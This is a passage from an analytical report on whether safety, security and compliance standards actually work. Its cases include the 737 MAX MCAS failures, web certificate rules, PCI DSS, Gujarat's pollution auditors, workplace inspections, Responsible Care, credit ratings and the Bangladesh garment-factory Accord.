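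Some participants doubted that anyone could predict safety from compliance. Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, imagined trying to prove mathematically that software which conforms to a standard must be correct. She thought the attempt would clarify the assumptions behind certification, though she did not claim that such a proof was possible. Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, saw little hope of knowing at delivery whether a system was fit for safe use. They thought people find this out by using the system, and that a better standard reduces the losses involved in finding out.

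Daniels chose an open-source program because he doubted that companies would release their software's service history, or even that they had it. Companies may fear that such data would help competitors or people who want to sue them, so Graydon and Holloway suggested that a trusted organisation could collect it, remove the companies' names and pass it to researchers. The companies with the worst records would still have the strongest reasons to refuse.

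### Comparing software standards with a pushchair standard

Researchers can also learn from the text of a standard, without company data. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, came across more than 250 software standards. They considered a standard effective if using it properly improved the software at a reasonable cost. They found no evidence that any standard was effective in this sense, and the wording was generally too vague for anyone to check.

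Fenton and Neil wanted each requirement to be clear to the developer and objectively checkable by an assessor. They sorted requirements into those about the product, the process of making it, and resources such as staff and tools, and wanted a sensible balance between the three. They also thought a standard should separate measuring what a developer has done from predicting whether the system will be safe. An assessor may be able to measure the developer's work well and still have little basis for predicting safety.

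One study compared software standards with the British standard for pushchairs. All 28 of the pushchair standard's requirements concern the pushchair itself, and an assessor can check every one objectively. A British defence standard for safety-critical software had 115 requirements, of which 88 concerned the development process and none concerned how the finished software performed in use. A draft of what became IEC 61508 required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", which an assessor could judge only by opinion.

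DO-178C does fairly well on objectivity, since an assessor can measure structural coverage or check for missing links between requirements and tests. It does worse on the criterion of balance. Graydon and Holloway note that none of its objectives directly measures how safe, or even how correct, the finished software is.

The comparison is a little unfair because a laboratory can test a pushchair until it breaks but can't run flight software for 3 billion hours. Fenton and Neil attribute much of the problem to software engineering being a young discipline, but even a mature discipline would still rely partly on process for software that must almost never fail.

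### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Ejere and killed all 157. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Boeing added the MCAS software because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. If the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that a high reading from either of two sensors was enough to trigger this movement. If a pilot corrected it and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

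On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few pushes. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also seem to have switched it off, but their aircraft still tended to pitch down. The flight data suggest that they later turned the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

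According to Daniels and Tudor, the MCAS code met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe because they let one bad sensor cause a dangerous movement. DO-178C would not have caught this, since it starts from the aircraft-level safety analysis and has developers check the code against requirements derived from it. Developers could trace every MCAS requirement and test every decision in the code without learning that pilots might be unable to cope with that movement.

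Boeing made the mistake earlier, when it rated the hazard of an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the middle category, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the failed sensor that might cause the activation. The test pilots therefore didn't face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the crews in both accidents had to deal with at the same time.

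A higher rating could have led to a different design. FAA regulations do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had rated the hazard catastrophic, it would have had to prevent one faulty sensor from triggering it. The rating therefore mattered much more than the number of DO-178C objectives it required.

Official investigators also looked beyond the code. The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash contained 89 findings, according to Bellamy (2019), and identified a misaligned sensor, gaps in pilot training and reporting, and flaws in the design and certification of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), noted that MCAS had gone from fairly mild to much more aggressive during development, and suggested that poor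 communication may have kept people from considering the consequences.

The panel concluded that a complex aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe. Because the MAX was a modified version of an existing aircraft, parts of it only had to meet regulations from 1967. Regulators could assess individual changes well under this system, but they did not have to assess how all the changes worked together.

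The transport committee of the US House of Representatives was more critical of the people involved. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), it blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by the company's managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Fortune (2020) reported that the committee's staff also criticised the conflict of interest in letting Boeing employees act for the regulator. Boeing and FAA officials maintained that the design had complied with the regulations. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, replied that the problem was that "it was compliant and not safe".

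JATR recommended assessing every change in relation to the whole aircraft, including its crew, and relying less on pilots to compensate for bad design. Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software and its requirements. Tudor's company sells tools for this. Such tools can find requirements that are incomplete or contradict each other. They would be less likely to detect a wrong assumption about how pilots will react if the requirement based on it is clear and consistent.

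## Have security standards for websites and card payments worked?

Websites and payment systems, unlike the 737 MAX's sensors, face attackers who can look for whatever a security standard leaves out. Private companies wrote a standard for each and required others to follow it without waiting for a law. Compliance looks far better for website certificates than for card payments, though part of the gap comes from how researchers measured compliance.

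### What a web certificate does

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority has signed the file to vouch for that link. The browser has a built-in list of trusted authorities and shows a warning if the certificate doesn't trace back to one of them.

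Almost any authority on the list can sign a certificate for almost any website, and in 2013 more than 400 organisations could sign certificates that browsers trusted. A bank's customers therefore depend on the most careless authority as well as the one the bank chose. An attacker who has a false certificate and controls part of the network between the customer and the bank can pose as the bank and read everything the customer types. Cui, Cao and Xiong describe this kind of interception as a typical use of forged certificates in *How is the Forged Certificates in the Wild*.

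In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates for Google and other sites. Somebody used the Google certificate to spy on Gmail users, mostly in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

### The certificate rules and the public logs

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements the same year. They set out what a certificate must contain, how an authority must check that an applicant controls the website, and how it must let browsers check whether a certificate has been cancelled. The forum can't punish anyone, but a browser maker can remove an authority from its list of trusted authorities. The browser then warns visitors to websites that use that authority's certificates, so few website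 owners would pay for one.

These rules would not have helped Google discover DigiNotar's false certificate, because Google had no way to see what DigiNotar had signed. Google responded to the breach by starting work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates. Gasser (2018) notes that the logs can greatly reduce detection time for attacks, though they don't prevent them.

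An authority sends each new certificate to the logs and gets back signed timestamps, which it normally includes in the certificate. APNIC's *Analyzing the certificate ecosystem using CT logs* (2018) reports that Google Chrome required logging for certificates issued from 30 April 2018. Under this rule, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to log the false Google certificate publicly or use one that Chrome rejected. A bank can discover certificates issued in its name that it never requested, but only if it monitors the logs.

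### Checking 240 million certificates

Software can check many of the rules by reading the certificate. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018) turned the Baseline Requirements and an older internet standard into 220 small tests. One test fails any certificate that doesn't use version 3 of the standard format. Breaking a "must" rule counted as an error, and ignoring a "should" rule counted as a warning. Each test applied only to certificates issued after its rule took effect, so newer certificates had to pass more tests.

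In tests of 240 million certificates that browsers trusted, the share with errors fell from 12.4% for certificates issued in 2012 to 2.9% for those issued in 2014 and 0.02% for those issued in 2017.

The 0.02% error rate understates how often the typical authority made errors. Three issuers, Let's Encrypt, Comodo and cPanel, had signed 80% of the certificates valid in July 2017. Let's Encrypt, the largest, is a non-profit that issues free certificates automatically, and it had made errors in only 13 of 37 million. The counts imply an error rate of about 1.1% for all other issuers. Nearly half of all issuing organisations had errors in at least a tenth of their certificates. Most of these organisations were small, and 18 had made an error in every certificate.

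The number of certificates with errors also fell, from about 287,000 in 2012 to about 24,000 in 2016, even though the total number issued grew about twentyfold. It's harder to say how much of this drop the Baseline Requirements caused. Automated issuing also reduces errors, because a program that fills in one certificate correctly will usually fill in later ones correctly too. But the requirements defined what counted as a correct certificate.

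### What a formatting error reveals

The most common error was not putting the website's name in the right field. This can cause trouble for browsers, but it doesn't normally help a thief. A false certificate can also be perfectly formatted. As Kumar and colleagues point out, software can't tell from a certificate whether the authority properly checked who controlled the website, which is what matters most to the bank's customers.

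Errors could still be a symptom of bad management. Kumar and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.71) between error rates and removal by browsers among the 16 issuers with more than 100,000 certificates. But the removed issuers in this group belonged to only two companies, and counting by parent company reduced the correlation to 0.58. There was no correlation among small authorities, because so many with high error rates stayed on the lists.

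The tests can also be wrong. One version of *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* gave D-Trust, a German certificate authority, an error rate of 99.8%, which an erratum attributed to a software bug. D-Trust could show the mistake because anyone could rerun the test on the same certificates. A company cannot dispute an auditor's opinion as easily.

Kumar and colleagues saw a slight risk that authorities would learn to pass the tests without fixing deeper problems. That risk has probably grown since March 2025, when the Baseline Requirements began requiring authorities to check each certificate automatically before signing it. The checks stop many mistakes before they reach a website, but they also make a low error rate less informative, since a badly run authority can achieve a low rate by installing the software.

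### How Symantec lost its certificate business

In 2015 Google found that Thawte, a certificate brand owned by the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said employees had made it for testing. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates.

In January 2017, an outside researcher used the logs to find more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. In March, Google's engineers said their investigation had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without supervising them properly. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading, and said the 127 certificates had harmed nobody.

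Google went ahead anyway, but gradually. Symantec's brands had issued about 5.2 million of the 61 million valid certificates, and rejecting them all at once would have put warnings on many websites. Chrome stopped accepting the older ones in spring 2018 and the rest that October, which gave website owners time to replace them. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

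Browser makers have also removed smaller authorities, such as WoSign, which had put false dates on certificates to get around a ban on an outdated algorithm. In 2025 Chrome announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one, after both repeatedly failed to comply. Eight years earlier, Kumar and colleagues had listed Chunghwa among the authorities with the worst error rates, with errors in all seven of its certificates, but that sample is too small to show that anyone should have predicted the removal.

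### How the card payment standard works

When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, much of the resulting fraud may cost the customer's bank more than it costs the shop. The big card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, therefore wrote a common standard for protecting card data, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 main requirements cover areas such as encryption, access to data, monitoring, and regular security testing. The networks have run it since 2006 through the PCI Security Standards Council. According to Verizon, whose consultants assess companies against the standard, PCI DSS has had 11 updates, and companies had until 31 March 2025 to comply with version 4.0.

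Through contracts, card networks require the banks that process shops' payments to adopt the standard, and those banks require the same of the shops. The journal article *PCI DSS and card brands* calls this a private regulatory system and considers participation mandatory for a company in the modern economy. Some states have also given the standard legal force. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, reports that Nevada wrote the standard into state law and protects compliant merchants from liability.

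The checks a shop needs depend on how many card transactions it handles. According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), shops with more than 6 million a year need an on-site audit by an approved assessor, and some with more than 1 million do too. Smaller online shops fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pay an approved company to scan their website from outside every quarter.

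The PCI Security Standards Council doesn't enforce the standard, as its technology chief noted in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. Enforcement falls mainly to the shop's bank. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry reports of fines from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, but there is no official public schedule. Fines of $100,000 a month could ruin a small shop, but for a company with Meta's revenue, a full year of them would total less than a thousandth of 1% of revenue.

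### How many companies comply?

The best-known figures come from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*. They are based on draft assessments done several months before each company's annual assessment, so they show whether companies keep their protections working when no deadline is near. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier annual assessment.

| Year | Companies meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
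|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The share of fully compliant companies in 2023 was about a quarter of its 2016 peak, yet the average company was missing a smaller share of the required controls. Full compliance is hard because one lapse is enough to lose it. A company with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the 12 requirements would meet all of them only 28% of the time. But an intruder may also need only one lapse, so counting only full compliance isn't unreasonable.

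The drop in 2023 is weaker evidence than it looks. Verizon partly blames the extra work of preparing for version 4.0. The samples were also small. The percentages for whole requirements fit a total of 34 companies in 2022 and 63 in 2023, which would mean that 11 of 34 complied fully in 2022 and 9 of 63 in 2023. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported that Verizon had been adding about 400 assessments a year around 2017. Verizon also chose the data rather than sampling shops at random, and it sells help with compliance, so it benefits if companies think they need more help.

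### Breaches at companies that had passed

In 2013 thieves stole details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, which officially complied with PCI DSS. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the theft to insecure practices on Target's internal networks and say that many other breached merchants were also known to be compliant.

Passing an assessment proves only that a company complied at that moment, and only for the sample of sites and systems the assessor checked, according to an earlier Verizon report quoted by Digital Transactions. A company can therefore pass in March and have a serious weakness by June.

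Defenders of the standard can point to how few breached companies were following it at the time. According to eWeek, Verizon found that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach met the requirement to track and monitor access when the breach happened. By comparison, 60% of the companies in the 2023 interim checks fully met it. This suggests that monitoring helps, but investigators who know that a thief got in may judge a company's monitoring more harshly than an assessor on a routine visit. Breached companies may also include many small shops that never hired an assessor, which could be weaker in other ways.

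Rahaman and colleagues tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle find from outside. They paid six scanning services between $250 and $2,995 a year to check it. Each service certified a version of the shop that still had major flaws. None of the approved scanners found the flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a shop's database through a web form. Some scanners detected problems that should have caused an automatic failure, such as a database that anyone on the internet could reach, but the services issued a certificate anyway.

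The researchers then used a less intrusive scanner on 1,203 online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. Some of these violations may be hard to exploit, so the share of shops that thieves could rob may be lower. But a certificate still gave customers and banks little information. Shops pay for their own scans, so scanning companies have the same reason to be lenient that steamboat inspectors had in 1838.

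Even a perfect scanner would miss six of the 35 flaws, because they concerned how the shop stored passwords and card numbers, which nobody can see from outside. For small shops, the standard relies on the owner's answers to questions about this storage.

### Would bigger fines help?

Park and Hastings argue that weak enforcement explains the low compliance. They compare a "success rate" of 32% for PCI DSS with 92% for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and 87% for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Both laws allow much larger penalties than PCI DSS does.

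The comparison doesn't support their argument, because they estimated the two laws' success from how rarely regulators punished anyone. For HIPAA, they divided 22 penalties in 2022 by roughly 2.75 million organisations, multiplied the result by 10,000, and subtracted it from 1 to get 92%. Multiplying by 100,000 instead would have given about 20%. A law would score 100% if regulators never punished anyone, however many organisations broke it.

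Park and Hastings argue more convincingly that banks are the wrong enforcers, because a shop's bank earns money from the shop's card payments and may lose the shop as a customer if it imposes a heavy fine. They propose having an independent body enforce the standard and publishing each company's compliance status. They prefer this to larger fines, which might make some shops stop accepting cards.

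### Who can see a violation, and who can act on it

Some of the apparent gap between the two standards arises because the certificate figure is a share of certificates, while Verizon's is a share of companies. The certificate authorities also did badly in 2017 when measured by organisation. Verizon's results look better when measured by individual control, because the average company had more than 92% of the required controls in place in every year from 2015 to 2023.

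Compliance with the certificate rules is nevertheless much easier to check. A website has to send its certificate to every visitor, and Kumar and colleagues' software can check 327,000 certificates an hour on one processor core, so an ordinary 16-core computer could check all 61 million certificates valid in July 2017 in about 12 hours. Examining a retailer's internal network takes a skilled assessor on site, with the retailer's permission, and the result is out of date as soon as somebody changes a setting. There are also far more retailers to check than certificate authorities.

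Outsiders can't see how certificate authorities check applicants, just as they can't see a shop's internal network. The logs partly make up for this, because a website's real owner can recognise a certificate it never requested. By contrast, card customers may notice a fraudulent payment, but they usually can't tell which shop lost their card number.

Browser makers also lose less than card networks do when they exclude a company. A browser maker doesn't depend on fees from the certificate authorities on its list, and a website can replace its certificate with one from another authority. If a card network excluded a large retailer, the network and the retailer's bank would lose its payments, and customers would have to find another way to pay. Target kept accepting cards after losing 40 million card numbers, whereas Symantec lost its certificate business even though no one had shown that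 a criminal had used one of the disputed certificates.

One problem with this power is that a few browser companies can close a business that millions of websites rely on, and an authority that disagrees has little chance of changing their minds. Another is that browser companies have less power over the largest authorities. Let's Encrypt had issued 61% of valid certificates by July 2017, so a browser maker that suddenly stopped trusting it would have driven many of its own users to a browser that still opened those sites.

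## Do audits and penalties make companies comply?

A regulator can't tell what a factory emits without sending somebody to measure it, whereas browser makers can check a certificate by reading it. Many regulators leave the measuring to auditors the factory picks and pays. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists tested what happens when someone else picks and pays the auditors.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

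Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to file a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports.

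Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

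The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors.

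Near the end of the second year, the engineers took readings at factories in both groups, soon after the auditors' visits. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor faking readings would choose that range because it is low enough to pass but not so low that it looks suspicious.

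| | Factory hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at those under the old system, so better auditors can't explain the drop.

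About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at the factories with assigned auditors, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The average effect depends partly on a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

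The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, while those slightly over the limit did very little, probably because they had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in less than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. If the regulator had never punished anyone, honest reports probably would not have led any factory to cut its pollution.

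We can't tell from the experiment which of the reforms mattered most, because the sample was too small to test them separately. There is some evidence that the bonuses made auditors more honest. Reported pollution at factories with assigned auditors had been falling during the first year, then jumped when the bonuses began. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could take the extra money and still write whatever the factory wanted.

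Two years may also be too short to see problems that could develop later, such as the engineers who checked the auditors taking bribes themselves. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they considered these figures far from definitive.

In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice. 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the new rules cited its findings. The statewide scheme may not have matched the study's 80% cut in false reports, because random assignment was only part of what the researchers tested, and the result may depend on how often somebody repeats the auditors' readings.

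### Random safety inspections

Government inspectors don't need to please a company to get paid. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examined whether their visits prevent injuries. California had picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited, using data from 1996 to 2006.

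Injuries fell by a little over 9% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The larger fall in cost suggests the inspections prevented some more serious injuries. The inspections had no detectable effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or company survival. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

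The study wasn't a full randomised experiment, despite the word "randomized" in its title, because the researchers didn't have the list from which California drew the workplaces. They chose the comparison group afterwards by matching industry, region and other characteristics. A US Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence as moderate for this reason, but noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

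The same researchers later ran a better test, using a federal programme that had chosen by lottery which of the country's most hazardous workplaces outside construction to inspect. This time they could compare the workplaces chosen with others in the same lottery that weren't. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for it. Over four years, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

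Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected. Adjusting for this raises the estimated reduction in injuries to 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so if the effect is real, preventing one injury cost roughly $4,250. The 4% estimate may be too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen.

The second study has the stronger design, so a single visit probably has an effect closer to 4% than to 9%, at least at workplaces like these. But neither study measures the overall effect of having inspectors. A manager who fits a guard to a saw because an inspector might come makes the workplace safer even if none does, and such managers could be in either group.

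### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to make its members safer without inspectors or fines. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to adopt it.

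Responsible Care is a management-system standard. Its six codes, including those on pollution and accident prevention, contained more than 100 practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": each company assessed its own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing.

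*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why such schemes can fail. Dirty companies may join to hide among cleaner ones (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once they have the label (moral hazard).

King and Lenox looked for both problems in the pollution reports that 3,606 chemical plants had to file with the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product. Companies that belonged to Responsible Care at the start polluted more than similar companies outside it, and then improved more slowly.

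The evidence that members did not improve faster than non-members is stronger than the evidence that the programme slowed their improvement. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This check is weak because it relies only on companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 chemical companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members.

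Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but much of the improvement came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing the attention of campaigners and the public to companies that had not joined.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. It estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones, gave only 0.66 per 100. But the same two economists found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants from 1988 to 2001.

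These findings can all be true. King and Lenox measured how fast companies improved, while the later pollution study estimated how much more a plant emitted because its owner was a member. A company can cut its pollution every year and still emit more than it would have outside the programme. Accidents are a separate matter, since a plant can release waste steadily for years without an explosion.

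Accidents also cost companies much more than the waste they may legally release, so companies have more to gain from preventing them. An explosion kills a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and gets into the newspapers, and accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Sharing good practice can be enough when companies already want to solve a problem and don't know how, as may have been the case with accidents, but it does less for a problem that is cheaper to ignore.

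The 69% figure is probably too high, though. Because companies choose whether to join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed something that pushed some companies into Responsible Care but had no other effect on accidents. They used pressure from pollution regulators. But a company under that pressure might also take better care of its pipes and valves, and the estimate of the programme's effect would then include any accidents this prevented.

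King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from informed outsiders. They compared Responsible Care with INPO, which also used peer pressure but had a government regulator behind it. From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cited a government report that gave his research with Lenox some credit for helping the programme "achieve its promise".

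The emissions data don't support that optimism. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that emissions fell at plants inside and outside the programme, but members' plants still emitted more. Certification had no statistically detectable effect on how fast members' emissions fell relative to other plants'.

This may be because Responsible Care's certifiers check a company's procedures, whereas Gujarat's auditors measured pollution. Certification might still have reduced accidents, which the emissions data wouldn't show.

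*Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), published by the same trade association under its current name, the American Chemistry Council, reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. Since 2017, members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45%, but their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The number of facilities reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, so the average facility may have improved. Without figures for companies outside the programme, we can't tell whether Responsible Care caused any of these changes.

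### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a kind of certificate for investors. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into bonds and needed top ratings to sell them, because many pension funds and other investors could hold only highly rated bonds. A bank that disliked one agency's view could hire another.

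The ratings turned out to be very inaccurate. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006.

Conflicts of interest were only part of the cause. The agencies' models relied heavily on years when American house prices had not fallen nationwide, and plenty of investors with no ratings to sell made the same mistake. But two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that some of the error was dishonest. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex mortgage-related securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap predicted later downgrades. The other found that an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the first had more business at stake.

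Reputation wasn't enough to keep rating agencies honest, though some economists had expected it to be, since a few large firms dominated the market and each had a valuable name to protect. An agency earned its fee immediately, but investors might not discover for years that a rating was wrong. The legal penalties also came long after the bonds had failed. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $860 million in 2017.

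In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that they would be paid even if the bank rejected their rating. But the bank could still choose an agency with a reputation for leniency. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to the riskiest kinds of bonds, which was closer to the Gujarat reform. The final law left the decision to the financial regulator, which studied the idea and did not adopt it.

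### The Ali Enterprises fire

In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. On 11 September the factory caught fire and more than 250 people died. Many could not get out because windows were barred and exits were locked or blocked.

RINA, an Italian company, issued the certificate and used a local firm for the inspection. RINA was accredited, so the factory had passed every formal check the system required. Because the factory was certified, its main customer, the German clothing chain KiK, did not have to rely on its own judgement of the building.

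A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. No safety inspector could have been expected to predict arson, but people need working exits whatever starts a fire, and an inspector could easily have seen the bars on the windows.

One disaster can't show that the auditors approved the factory because they wanted its business. They may have been incompetent, or the managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit. Better training would help with incompetence and unannounced visits would help with deception, but neither would do much about a certifier that loses business when it fails a factory. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence about the effect of incentives, because the same auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed.

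### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the eight-storey Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked two of the factories inside against a European code on working conditions, but the code did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. It differed from the Ali Enterprises audit in almost every way that mattered:

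- The brands paid for the inspections through a common fund, and an independent chief inspector ran them. Factories could not choose their inspectors.
- The Accord published each factory's inspection report and repair plan, so workers, unions and journalists could see which repairs were late.
- If a factory refused to make repairs after repeated warnings, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. More than a hundred factories lost their access to these brands.
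- The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to fix factories that supplied it.

When the first agreement ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the problems found in its first inspections, a figure that later passed 90%. Repairs included installing fire doors, removing locks from exits and strengthening columns. The share of factories that had finished every repair was much lower, and many factories had missed their original deadlines by years. The most expensive work, such as fire alarms and structural repairs, tended to come last, so the percentage of repairs completed probably overstates how much of the danger was removed.

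It's less clear that the binding contract was essential. North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, set up a rival scheme called the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to enforce the brands' promises. The Alliance also inspected factories and cut off those that refused to make repairs, and it reported that 93% of repairs were complete by 2018. The two schemes shared many factories, so the Accord may have contributed to the Alliance's figure. But the similar results suggest that losing orders mattered more to factory owners than the threat of arbitration, which applied only to brands. Arbitration may have mattered more for keeping the brands committed after public attention faded.

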